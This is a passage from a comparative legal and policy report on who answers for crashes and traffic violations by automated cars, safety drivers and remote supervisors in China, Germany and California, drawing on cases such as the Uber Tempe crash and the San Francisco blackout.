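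Wang's case decided less than some coverage suggested. Caixin's *China’s Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026) took it to mean that human drivers keep primary responsibility until cars reach full autonomy. But Wang's system was Level 2, as All About Industries' *China clarifies regulations and liability issues for assistance systems* noted. The court convicted him because the driver "is still the one who actually performs the driving tasks". That is true at Level 2 but not at Level 3, where the court would need a different reason to convict.

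A drunk Level 3 driver would probably still be convicted, because he has to be fit to take over. It is harder to tell from Wang's case what would happen to a sober driver who was reading when the system made a mistake. The case is even less useful for a Level 4 taxi, where a drunk passenger can sleep in the back as in any other taxi. The draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would keep the distinction between driver assistance and automated driving. According to the summary in *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, a car with only driver assistance counts as an ordinary vehicle, and so does an automated car with its system switched off. The summary includes no rule on whether a Level 3 driver may look away.

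Even when the driver is responsible for the crime, others may also have to pay for the damage. Under the Supreme People's Court's opinion of 7 September 2026 on disputes involving AI, if a driver's fault and a defect in a car with driver assistance jointly cause a crash, the victim may claim from both the driver and the manufacturer or seller.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

Late on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

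The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's path. It identified the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action so that the car would not brake hard at false alarms, and was relying on the safety driver to step in. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

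Vasquez had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the collision. The Tempe police calculated that she had spent almost seven of the last 22 minutes looking down, and concluded that she could have stopped in time if she had been watching the road. Her lawyers later said that she had only been listening to the show and had been checking work messages.

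The investigators named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors. Uber had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one a few months earlier. It had cameras facing its drivers but rarely checked the recordings. Whenever its own system was driving, Uber also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. The investigators found that Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did also contributed.

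Only the safety driver, Vasquez, was prosecuted. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, and the governor of Arizona suspended its testing in the state. In 2019 a county prosecutor concluded that there was no basis for charging the company with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

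### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes this pattern, in which people misattribute responsibility for an automated system's behaviour to a human who had limited control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the reputation of the company behind it. Her main examples, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, predate driverless cars. In both, she argues, public accounts concentrated on the operators' errors and neglected the design that had left them confused about what the machine was doing.

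*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) provides some experimental support for the idea. Participants read descriptions of crashes in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. They mostly blamed whichever had made a mistake, but when both had, they blamed the machine less than its share of the error seemed to warrant. Judges or jurors with the same tendency would be too lenient towards manufacturers in the crashes that companies hire safety drivers to prevent.

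Chu and colleagues interviewed 26 safety drivers for *Work with AI and Work for AI* (2023) and found that the drivers felt forced to take on risks that had built up earlier in the cars' development. They worked with software they knew was defective, because finding its defects was part of the job.

Vasquez is a less clear example of Elish's argument than she first appears. She had no say in how the software classified pedestrians or in the decision to remove her colleague from the car. But she had a brake pedal, several seconds to use it and an explicit instruction to watch. She chose to use her phone, and if the police calculation is right, she was the last person who could have prevented the death. Elish's argument applies more directly to someone who was watching properly, had half a second to respond and was punished by the law for being the person in the seat.

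The best reply to Elish is that someone must have a reason to watch the road. During testing, the company knows that its software will make mistakes and depends on a human to catch them. If safety drivers faced no punishment for looking at their phones, more of them would probably do so, and more pedestrians would die. If only the company faced punishment, it could supervise its drivers more closely, but it could not make them pay attention every second.

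This reply holds only for things a person can choose to do. A penalty can influence whether a safety driver puts a phone away, stays sober or leaves the monitoring system alone. It does little to stop the driver's mind from wandering after 40 minutes of uneventful motorway, because that isn't a choice, but the company can shorten the shifts or put a second person in the car. A sensible rule would therefore punish the safety driver for using a phone and the company for setting an eight-hour shift. Shenzhen's Article 51 does not make this distinction.

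### Can people do the job?

Psychologists have tested two different skills that the rules require of drivers. Germany's Level 3 drivers have to respond to a request to take over, whereas test drivers and Shenzhen's Level 3 drivers have to notice trouble without being prompted.

Most research on take-over requests uses a driving simulator. A volunteer sits in a simulated car that drives itself along a motorway, and often plays a game or reads. Then an alarm sounds, perhaps because a broken-down vehicle is blocking the lane a few seconds ahead, and the researchers measure how long the volunteer takes to brake or steer. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), a meta-analysis by Zhang, de Winter, Varotto and colleagues, combined the results of 129 studies.

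The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for different experimental conditions ranged from less than one second to almost 20. At 130 kilometres per hour, a car covers nearly 100 metres in 2.7 seconds. People responded faster when the situation was urgent, when the alarm used sound or vibration, and when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment. They responded more slowly if they were holding a phone or tablet, or doing another visual task. The researchers found no consistent effect of age.

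They also found that in conditions where volunteers were slower on average, their times varied more, and some were very slow. This matters for a legal duty that applies to every driver, because a warning long enough for the average person will be too short for many others.

Drivers can also take over quickly but badly. Gold, Damböck, Lorenz and Bengler compared warnings of five and seven seconds in *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013). With the shorter warning, volunteers acted sooner but generally made worse decisions and checked their mirrors less. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton let 26 drivers resume control when they felt ready, with no hazard to avoid. When they had nothing else to do, the drivers took a median of about 4.6 seconds, with a range of 1.9 to 25.7. The median rose to about 6.1 seconds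 when they had been reading. People can act within three seconds, but many would rather take longer, and they may drive better if they do.

Simulator studies probably overestimate how well human drivers respond to requests to take over. Volunteers know they are in an experiment and expect something to happen soon. An owner who has used the system every day for a year without a request has much less reason to expect one.

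The evidence is worse for people who must keep watch without being prompted. Psychologists have known since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth studied the problem for the Royal Air Force, that people looking out for rare signals begin to miss them within about half an hour. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) found the same effect in 22 people who monitored the road from a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. As time went on, they detected fewer hazards and responded more slowly to the ones they caught. They also found the work stressful.

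*Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (2024), a later study by the same three researchers, found that vigilance declines more when people monitor an automated car than when they drive themselves. Manual driving apparently helps keep people alert, and automation removes that help while still requiring them to notice hazards. A safety driver may therefore be less attentive after an hour than the same person would be driving an ordinary car.

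Drivers who keep their eyes on the road may still fail to step in when an automated car needs them to. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten, Gustavsson and colleagues, 2018) describes a test-track experiment with 76 people. Participants had been told that they remained responsible, and the cars drove almost perfectly for about half an hour. Then a stationary car or a large bag appeared in the lane, and the system did not react. Reminders had kept the participants' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of them still crashed while looking at the obstacle. Many had come to expect the car to deal with it.

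These results count against Shenzhen's approach more than Germany's. Article 35 relies on drivers to stay watchful for the whole journey, which people do badly, and Article 51 punishes them when they fail. The German rule requires drivers to take over when prompted, which most people can do with enough notice. Its weakness is that a system that has not detected an obstacle will not prompt anyone to take over. The driver is then much less likely to prevent the crash than a watchful one would be, and German law accepts that risk.

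### If nobody takes over

Regulators have begun to require cars to handle a driver who does not respond. Under UN Regulation 157, the international approval standard for Level 3 lane-keeping systems that Germany applies, the car must check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available, using signs such as blinking or deliberate head movements to judge availability. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins to stop. That is almost four times the average takeover time in the meta-analysis, although some of the drivers who set their own pace took longer.

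China is moving in the same direction. In February 2026, the government published draft rules requiring a Level 3 car to pull over if its driver fails to respond, according to Caixin's *China raises safety bar for Level 3 autonomous cars* (2026). It issued the final standard on 30 July, effective 1 July 2027. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that the standard also requires the system to monitor whether a Level 3 driver can take over, and to drive at least as safely as a qualified and attentive human.

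This kind of monitoring can detect an empty seat or closed eyes, and might well have stopped Wang before he reached the passenger side. It probably wouldn't have helped the 21 people on the test track much, because they were awake, in their seats and looking straight ahead.

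## The remote supervisor

When a company takes the safety driver out of the car, someone in an office usually still monitors it. That person sees the road through the car's cameras over a radio link, and may be monitoring other cars at the same time. Legislators have had to decide whether this person is driving and how many cars one person may handle. Whether the person counts as a driver matters after a crash, because a driver generally has greater legal duties than someone who gives advice.

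### Germany's technical supervisor

Under section 1d of the German Road Traffic Act (published online by the Gewerbeaufsicht Baden-Württemberg), the technical supervisor can switch the car off and approve manoeuvres, but is not a driver because they do not steer.

Suppose a delivery van blocks a narrow street and a driverless car can pass only by crossing a solid white line. The car may not break a traffic rule on its own. It must enter a minimal risk condition, propose a way round the van and send the supervisor enough data to judge the proposal. Under section 1f, the supervisor must assess the proposal and approve it if the data allow a judgement and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. The car then drives round the van by itself. If its sensors show that the manoeuvre would put someone at risk, it must stay where it is, so a careless approval does not necessarily cause a crash.

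Supervisors must also switch off the driving function without delay when the car signals that they need to, and respond to its status reports. When the car enters a minimal risk condition, they must contact the passengers at once.

Each of these duties begins with a signal from the car. Section 1f therefore does not require anyone to watch the traffic for hours, the kind of task people did badly in the vigilance experiments. The drawback, as at Level 3, is that the car sends no signal about a cyclist it has failed to detect.

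An ordinance from the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr requires a supervisor to have a degree or a state technician's certificate in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering. The supervisor also needs training from the car's manufacturer and a driving licence for that class of vehicle, and can't have more than three penalty points.

With the keeper's consent, the supervisor can use helpers who have three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. Helpers retrain with the manufacturer at least once a year and take a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns. One engineer could therefore run a control room staffed mostly by people without engineering degrees.

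The ordinance does not limit how many cars one person may supervise, but before the state authority approves an operating area, the keeper must prove that someone can switch the cars off and approve manoeuvres at all times. The authority must withdraw its approval if it learns that the keeper can no longer guarantee this.

After a minimal risk stop, the supervisor must find out what triggered it and whether it was necessary before letting the car continue. If a defect caused the stop, the supervisor must drive the car manually until the defect is fixed. If the stopped car endangers or obstructs traffic, it must leave the road immediately, and the supervisor investigates afterwards using the stored data.

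Some companies want lighter duties. In its position paper *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), Bitkom, a German digital industry association, objects to the full inspection every 90 days and the daily test drive because the cars continuously diagnose themselves. It also asks why keepers and supervisors should supply register extracts that authorities could retrieve themselves. The complaint about paperwork is reasonable, but the argument about self-diagnosis is weaker, since such a system finds only the faults its engineers designed it to find.

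The German Bundestag's research service describes the supervisor as a new party who can be held liable, but a victim still has to prove the supervisor's fault. Fault would be easy to prove if the supervisor had approved a manoeuvre without looking at the pictures, but hard if they had looked carefully and a parked lorry had hidden a child from view. The keeper's insurance must cover the supervisor's liability, and German courts generally make an employer bear the cost of an employee's slight negligence. Supervisors therefore run little financial risk from an honest mistake, but they can still be prosecuted if someone is hurt.

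### Germany's remote drivers

Germany has had separate rules since 1 December 2025 for people who steer a car from outside it. They are set out in the Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), which expires on 30 November 2030. A remote driver is legally the driver for as long as they are controlling the car or should be, so someone who walks away from the console mid-journey is still the driver.

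The burden of proof depends on whether the person in the control room steers the car or only approves its manoeuvres. The law firm CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren* explains that section 18 of Germany's Road Traffic Act, with its presumption of fault, applies to remote drivers, while the company that operates the system counts as the keeper. A victim would therefore have a much easier claim against someone who steers remotely than against a colleague in the same room who only approves manoeuvres.

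A remote driver must be at least 21, work for the keeper under an employment contract, and have held a European licence for three continuous years. They must meet the medical standards for drivers who carry passengers. Their training covers the delay in the video link and cybersickness, the nausea that screens can cause. The ordinance forbids them to drive more than one vehicle at a time and applies the usual limits on driving hours. Both the driver and the console must be in Germany.

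The ministry also regulated the delay itself. The time the camera picture takes to reach the driver, plus the time a command takes to reach the car, should not exceed 0.2 seconds. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels 2.8 metres in that time. If the delay grows, the driver has to slow down until the car again covers no more than that distance before a command takes effect:

adjusted speed = current speed × 0.2 ÷ delay in seconds

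With a delay of 0.25 seconds, 50 kilometres per hour becomes 40. With a delay of 0.4 seconds, it becomes 25.

### California's remote drivers and assistants

California distinguishes remote drivers from remote assistants in a similar way. Someone who marks a route around a fallen tree but lets the car decide how to steer and brake is only an assistant.

The California DMV treats remote drivers much like test drivers. The manufacturer must identify each of them to the department, which issues individual permits, and their driving records must meet the same standards. They also need training and certification for each type of remote driving task. The manufacturer has to assess the risk of fatigue, but the rules limit working hours only for remote drivers of heavy commercial vehicles. The California State Assembly points out that taxi and ride-hailing drivers may not drive for more than 12 hours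 in any 24-hour period.

In California, a remote assistant needs only a valid driving licence, and training and certification for each type of request. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had planned to issue individual permits to assistants too, but dropped the idea after objections. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the permits are meant to give the DMV oversight of driving records, whereas assistants give guidance while the car keeps continuous control. The DMV also thought permits would burden companies whose assistants may come and go often.

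This makes sense as far as driving records are concerned. But an assistant who wrongly tells a waiting car that a junction is clear could cause a crash without driving it. California relies mostly on the manufacturer's training to prevent this, while Germany at least puts an engineer in charge of the people who approve manoeuvres.

The California DMV told the Assembly committee that a foreign driving licence is valid for remote staff, so they can work outside the United States. Working abroad is probably more practical for assistants than for remote drivers, who must be enrolled in the state programme that reports changes in driving records. A short delay also matters less when the car is stopped and waiting for advice. After a crash, however, a victim's lawyer may find it harder to question a witness in another country.

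California has no fixed staffing ratio either. A manufacturer must describe how it decides the number of assistants who must be available at a given time. Since 1 July 2026, the DMV has required companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds on a dedicated line, and the person who answers must know what is happening around the car. The 30-second limit also applies when a police officer or firefighter uses the voice link in the car.

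### Cars per person in China

Chinese authorities are more willing to limit the number of cars per remote supervisor. In late 2023, the Ministry of Transport issued trial guidelines for automated vehicles in commercial transport. They require a driver in every Level 3 or Level 4 taxi. A fully automated taxi may instead have a remote safety officer if the city government agrees and the car stays in a designated area. Each remote officer may supervise at most three cars. Read literally, "fully automated" excludes the Level 4 robotaxis that companies actually run, as it does in Shenzhen's regulations.

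Shanghai initially requires one person per vehicle and can later allow one person for three. Shenzhen's 2022 regulations set no ratio because they give the remote supervisor no duties. A paid service there would have to take its ratio from the national limit of three cars per person and the conditions of its own trial.

Beijing's regulations set no number of cars per monitor either, although platform monitors, like the safety officers in the cars, must watch the traffic and take over when necessary. A monitor with three cars has to watch three streams of traffic for rare events, and if two cars need someone to take over at once, one has to wait. This cannot happen to Germany's remote drivers, who may drive only one car at a time. Germany's technical supervisors do not have to watch the traffic.

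An inspector can check a fixed ratio by counting people and cars, but the ratio takes no account of how often the cars need help. A company whose cars need help once a week must hire as many people as one whose cars need it every ten minutes, so the rule gives neither much reason to improve its software. It also makes driverless taxis expensive, since a third of a person's time for each car costs a large part of what a human driver would.

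### When many cars need help at once

On an ordinary day, one assistant can look after many cars. If each car sends one request an hour and each request takes a minute to handle, an assistant with 30 cars is busy for only half of each hour, and few cars wait long.

This changes if one event affects the whole fleet. Suppose the traffic lights fail across a city, and each car drives for five minutes after getting help before it needs help at another junction. An assistant who works without a break and spends one minute on each car takes 30 minutes to help 30 cars. In those 30 minutes, each car drives for five minutes, gets help for one and waits for 24. At any moment, about four-fifths of the fleet is stopped, waiting for help.

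If *r* is the number of cars per assistant, *s* the minutes each request takes and *d* the minutes a car drives between requests, then

average wait = *r* × *s* − *d* − *s*

as long as the result is positive. If it is zero or negative, the assistants can roughly keep up. The table shows the average wait when a car drives for five minutes between requests.

| Cars per assistant | Each request takes one minute | Each request takes three minutes |
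|---|---|---|
| 3 | Almost none | About 1 minute |
| 10 | 4 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 30 | 24 minutes | 82 minutes |

The calculation shows why a company cannot judge its staffing from an average day. With 30 cars, an assistant is normally idle half the time, but the cars face waits of 24 minutes when they all need help for the same reason. The inputs are invented, and a real company could shorten the wait by calling in more staff or sending cars to a depot.

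It also gives some support to the Chinese limit of three, because at that ratio the fleet copes with one-minute requests and almost copes with three-minute ones. Instead of fixing a ratio, a regulator could ask each company how long its cars would wait if half of them requested help within five minutes, and refuse a permit if the wait was too long.

### The San Francisco blackout

The power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, during which Waymo cars stopped 1,593 times, was a real test of this kind. According to the California State Assembly, dispatchers called the company 31 times and were on hold for 53 minutes during one of those calls. The mayor himself eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the cars leave the streets.

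Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person before they cross. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog delayed some responses.

This fits the calculation fairly well. With three cars per assistant and a minute per request, long waits should have been rare, so Waymo probably either had far more cars per assistant or took much longer over each request. We can't tell which from the number of stops alone. Some of the cars may also have been stuck in ordinary traffic jams caused by the blackout.

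The 53-minute hold is harder to excuse. At ten minutes each, the 31 calls would have taken about five hours of work, which a few people could have done in an evening. The company may have had too few people on that line, or moved them to help the cars. The 30-second rule, which came into force six months later, addresses this problem directly, but it sets no time limit for answering the cars. A dispatcher could now reach someone within 30 seconds and still wait for the street to clear.

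An assistant who dealt with one request after another that evening did nothing wrong. The employer decided how many assistants would be on duty and whether it could call in more. Waymo's engineers decided that a car should sometimes request confirmation at a dark signal, and what it should do while it waited. The company has since updated the software to help the cars handle dark signals, which suggests that the design was at least part of the problem. The queue would have been shorter with more assistants or with cars that needed confirmation less often.

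Waymo employs both the engineers and the assistants, so it makes little difference to an outsider which of them was at fault. It would matter more in a German city where a bus company is the keeper and bought its vehicles from a manufacturer. The bus company might have followed the manufacturer's advice on staffing and still ended up with a fleet that blocked the streets.

Suppose that, during the blackout, a motorcyclist had run into a robotaxi that had been standing at a dark junction for ten minutes.

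In Germany, the keeper's insurer would pay her, less a share for any carelessness of her own, because a car standing in traffic still counts as in operation. The supervisor could defend against a personal claim by pointing to the backlog, because a duty to act "without delay" means without culpable delay, and nobody can assess 40 proposed manoeuvres at once.

The German keeper would have more trouble with the authorities, because it promised that someone could approve manoeuvres at all times. It might argue that nobody could have foreseen the power cut, but the ordinance tells authorities to disregard unforeseeable circumstances only when they judge whether an operating area is suitable. The rule on withdrawing approval when nobody can approve manoeuvres contains no such exception. The duty to clear obstructing cars from the road immediately would be even harder to meet, since it might require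 dozens of people on the streets.

In California, the motorcyclist would not have to identify the assistant responsible for the car, because an employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work. She could also argue that the company itself was careless because it staffed only for ordinary days or designed cars that all needed help at once. Under the 2026 rules, her lawyer could ask for the staffing description the company gave the DMV and compare it with the number of people on duty that night.

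In China, liability for a collision between a motorcycle and a car depends on fault, so the ratio of monitors to cars could become important evidence. A company with one person for six cars would have broken a simple rule, while one with a person for every three would argue that it had done what the ministry asked, even if the cars waited for ten minutes. The Beijing monitor is in the weakest position of the remote workers, because the regulations require monitors to take over when necessary and an overloaded monitor cannot. If a court or an employer blamed the monitor for this, it would be a clear case of Elish's moral crumple zone.

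Most of the people delayed that evening would probably have had no claim under German, Californian or Chinese law, because road accident rules cover injuries and damaged property but generally not lost time. The public's main protection against a repeat is therefore a regulator who knows how long the cars stay stopped.

California's revised rules require companies to report every "vehicle immobilization". The committee's paper uses the blackout as an example, but the DMV's definition covers only a stop in a traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. A car that waits 20 minutes for a remote assistant and then drives away by itself does not appear to count. According to the paper, Waymo's cars eventually completed their trips and returned to their depot, so the company might not have to report many of the 1,593 stops if they happened again.

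## When the manufacturer answers

When a driverless car makes an illegal turn, the manufacturer is usually the only party that can correct the software. The manufacturer may have to answer to the police or a regulator if the car broke a traffic rule, or to an injured person if the car was defective. Either can happen without the other, because an illegal turn may hurt no one and a defective car can injure someone without breaking a traffic rule.

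### California's notice of noncompliance

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, a city south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo robotaxi for an illegal U-turn. The car yielded to their lights and siren, and they reached a company representative through its voice link. According to Particle News' *California police pull over driverless Waymo after illegal U-turn*, they could not write a ticket because their forms did not allow for a car without a human driver.

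Parking tickets had never caused this difficulty, because they go to whoever owns the car. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) reports that Waymo received 4,178 in San Francisco in 2025 and another 4,131 by 19 July 2026.

Since 1 July 2026, a California police officer who sees an alleged violation by a driverless car has been able to issue the manufacturer a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance. Under the state DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer may tell the remote operator that a notice is coming, and then leaves it with the car's registration papers or hands it to a company representative at the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the police send it to the company's address.

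The manufacturer must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. An officer who reasonably believes that the car's driving put other people at risk of injury can mark the notice for priority review, which shortens the deadline to 24 hours. The DMV's Jonathan Groveman told the Miami Herald that the department reviews each incident, investigates if necessary and decides what the company must fix. The DMV can request video and data on the car's speed, braking and steering.

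The notice carries no fine. *No driver, no excuse* (newmobility.news, 2026) nevertheless reported that manufacturers could be "fined directly" for moving violations, and *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* (Asperin, 2026) called the notices traffic citations. The California State Assembly found no specified penalties and thought it unclear what action, if any, the DMV could take because of a notice. The consequences are clearer for a manufacturer that fails to forward a notice on time. Under the DMV's memo, the department may restrict, suspend or revoke its driverless permit.

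The procedure also relies on the company to report itself. Police do not have to send the DMV a copy of the notice, and according to the Assembly's paper, they probably had no clear way to check whether a notice had arrived. The memo does not provide for publishing the notices or their results, so outsiders cannot readily tell how many notices officers have issued or whether any led to a change in the software. Requiring police to send a copy straight to the DMV would end the reliance on self-reporting at almost no cost.

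The case for adding a fine in California is less obvious. Waymo's parking fines in San Francisco since January 2025 total nearly 1 million dollars, or about 120 dollars each. Spread over more than a million passenger trips a month across the state, they come to a few cents a trip, which a company can treat as a running cost.

Moving violations could be more expensive, because every car in a fleet may run the same software. Suppose an update makes 1,000 cars roll through a stop sign twice a day. At 200 dollars a ticket, the company would owe 400,000 dollars a day if police saw every violation, but they would probably see very few. The company's logs could reveal nearly all of them. A regulator that can read those logs and restrict the fleet is more likely to get the fault fixed than police who can only write tickets.

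The DMV has such powers through the permit system. On 17 November 2026 it barred Waymo from state freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard", according to Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. It did so because robotaxis had driven through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, reports that the state will also fine companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes.

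### Shenzhen fines the owner

Shenzhen had dealt with the ticketing problem three years before the San Bruno stop. Under Article 51 of its regulations, available in English as the Shenzhen Justice Bureau's *Administration of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (2024), the traffic police punish the owner and manager when a fully automatic car with no driver breaks a traffic rule, but they don't issue demerit points. National law sets a fine of 20 to 200 yuan for most driving violations, although Shenzhen has some higher fines. Without the points, the penalty means little to a large company.

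If the owner also wrote the software, Article 51 holds the right party responsible. But a private owner can only pay the fine and complain to the carmaker. The carmaker may not otherwise hear about the violation, because Article 49 lets companies obtain anonymised data on their products' violations only if the traffic police consent.

In Shenzhen, manufacturers have duties concerning dangerous defects. Under Article 33, a manufacturer that learns of a possible defect must investigate it and report the result to the market regulator. If it confirms that the defect endangers life or property, it must stop production and sales and recall the product. A tendency to make illegal U-turns on empty streets might not count as such a defect.

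### China's draft Article 97

The national draft would reverse Shenzhen's choice. Under Article 97 of the *Road Traffic Safety Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised Draft)*, the manufacturer or importer would answer for a traffic violation that occurs while the automated driving system is active. A company that believes the system was unrelated to the violation would have to prove it.

English-language reports often say that the manufacturer must "handle" the violation, which makes it sound like an administrative chore. The Chinese phrase, quoted by Xinhua, is *jieshou chuli*, which means submitting to be dealt with, as a driver does when settling a ticket with the traffic police.

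A manufacturer could probably avoid punishment by showing that the camera had misread a number plate, or that the violation was an expired inspection sticker. A harder case is a car that breaks a new speed limit because its owner has ignored a map update for three months. The system was plainly involved, so under the draft's wording the manufacturer would be punished for a violation the owner could have prevented.

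Article 97 makes no exception for cars with someone in the driver's seat, so it would also help Shenzhen's Level 3 drivers, whom the police currently punish even for violations the system commits. But the draft does not specify whether a driver shares the blame if they ignore a request to take over and the car then stops illegally. In Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law*, Zheng Fei, a law professor who advised the government on these provisions, calls the handover between system and human an unresolved issue.

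The penalty is also undecided. Article 103 leaves the procedure for handling violations to the Ministry of Public Security and other departments. If they fine carmakers the same amounts that drivers pay now, Article 97 will spare private owners the fines but hardly affect the carmakers. Something like demerit points for a software version would be more useful, because a pattern of violations could then lead to an investigation.

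Chinese bills normally go through three readings, so the wording of the draft may still change.

The table shows who would answer for the San Bruno U-turn under each set of rules.

| Rules | Who answers for the U-turn | What happens to them |
|---|---|---|
| California | Manufacturer | A notice and a DMV review, but no fine |
| Shenzhen, registered car | Owner and manager | A fine without demerit points |
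| Beijing | Unclear, because the city refers to national law, which assumes a human driver | Unclear |
| China's draft law | Manufacturer or importer, unless it proves the system was unrelated | Left to later rules |
| Germany | Nobody automatically | A fine only for someone who negligently broke a duty of their own |

### Why Article 97 does not settle compensation

Article 97 covers only traffic violations, but much of the coverage treated it as a rule about crashes. In China Youth Daily's report on the draft (2026), the law professor Zheng Zhifeng goes straight from violations to accidents and says it is no longer very appropriate to hold the driver responsible once a system is driving. That may be good policy, but Article 97 doesn't establish it for accidents.

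Compensation remains in the general chapter on crashes, where Article 91 keeps the present order of payment. Article 93 makes manufacturers and sellers liable "in accordance with the law" if a defective vehicle or part causes a crash, so a victim's claim against them falls under ordinary product liability. Sixth Tone also reports Zheng Fei's view that the provisions do not fully address civil compensation.

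Under Article 97, if a privately owned Level 3 car ran a red light and injured a pedestrian, the police would punish the carmaker. The pedestrian would still claim first from the insurer and then from the car's side, which in practice probably means the owner. The owner would then have to try to recover the money from the carmaker.

The punishment could still affect the compensation claim indirectly. When two motor vehicles collide in China, fault decides who pays, and a traffic violation is good evidence of fault. A finding that the automated car ran the light would therefore help the other motorist. It would also give the owner some basis for a claim against the carmaker, although running a red light does not by itself prove that the car was defective.

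### What Germany requires of manufacturers

Germany gives the manufacturer of a Level 4 car duties that apply before anything goes wrong. Section 1f(3) of the Road Traffic Act requires it to:

- prove to the Federal Motor Transport Authority and the competent state authority, throughout the car's development and operation, that its electronics and connected systems are secure against attack
- carry out a risk assessment, and show the authorities how it did so and how it has protected critical parts against the dangers it found
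- prove that the radio link is secure enough for autonomous driving
- write a system description and an operating manual, and make a binding declaration that the car meets the statutory technical requirements
- offer training to the people involved in running the car, including in the technical supervisor's tasks
- report any tampering to both authorities without delay and take the necessary countermeasures.

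A manufacturer that neglects these duties risks losing its approval, but section 1f does not make it compensate anyone. The keeper remains strictly liable for the car's operation. A victim can claim from the manufacturer only under the Product Liability Act, which requires a defect but not fault, or under the Civil Code's general rule on negligence.

The declaration may help such a victim. The technical requirements include the ability to obey traffic rules without human help and a system designed to avoid accidents. A manufacturer that has declared that its car meets these requirements will find it awkward to argue that nobody was entitled to expect it to. A lawyer could also argue that section 1f exists to protect other road users, so that breaking it gives them a claim for damages under the Civil Code. German courts have had little opportunity to rule on this argument.

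### Proving a defect in a system that learned to drive

Under German law, a driving system is defective if it was less safe than people were entitled to expect. Courts in many American states consider whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

These tests suit ordinary programming errors. In October 2021, a test car belonging to Pony.ai, a Chinese-American robotaxi company, hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. According to the California State Assembly, federal investigators found that tiny rounding discrepancies could make a diagnostic function wrongly conclude that the car's location data did not match. The driving system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. An engineer could identify the faulty code, correct it and explain both versions to a judge.

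If a perception model mistakes a cyclist for part of the background, there may be no faulty line of code. The model's behaviour depends on numerical values that were learned from a huge number of examples, not written by hand. One miss proves little, so the cyclist's lawyer has to compare the system with a benchmark to show that it should have done better.

The easiest comparison is again with a careful human driver. The manufacturer will reply that its system prevents many crashes that humans cause, and that a court should judge the design by its whole record. That is a reasonable argument for allowing the system on the road, but a less convincing reason not to pay the cyclist, especially if the manufacturer could have corrected this weakness.

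To show that it could have, her expert can run the car's recorded sensor data through another version of the software. If a version that existed at the time would have braked, that is strong evidence of a better design. But retraining a model to fix one error can create others. Suppose that in ten million encounters with cyclists the old version misses 30 and the new one misses 10, but the new one also brakes for shadows and causes 25 more rear-end collisions. The expert then has to compare the injuries under each version, because counting only missed cyclists would be misleading.

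The German Product Liability Act excuses a manufacturer if scientific and technical knowledge, when it put the product on the market, could not have revealed the defect. That date made sense for cars that left the factory in their final form, but it fits badly when the manufacturer changes the software afterwards. The new EU Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, takes more account of software and updates.

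California makes this kind of case somewhat easier for the victim than American law generally does. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a 1978 decision of the state's supreme court, a victim can show that a product's design caused her injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The cyclist would still need experts, but the company would have to provide the main justification for its model.

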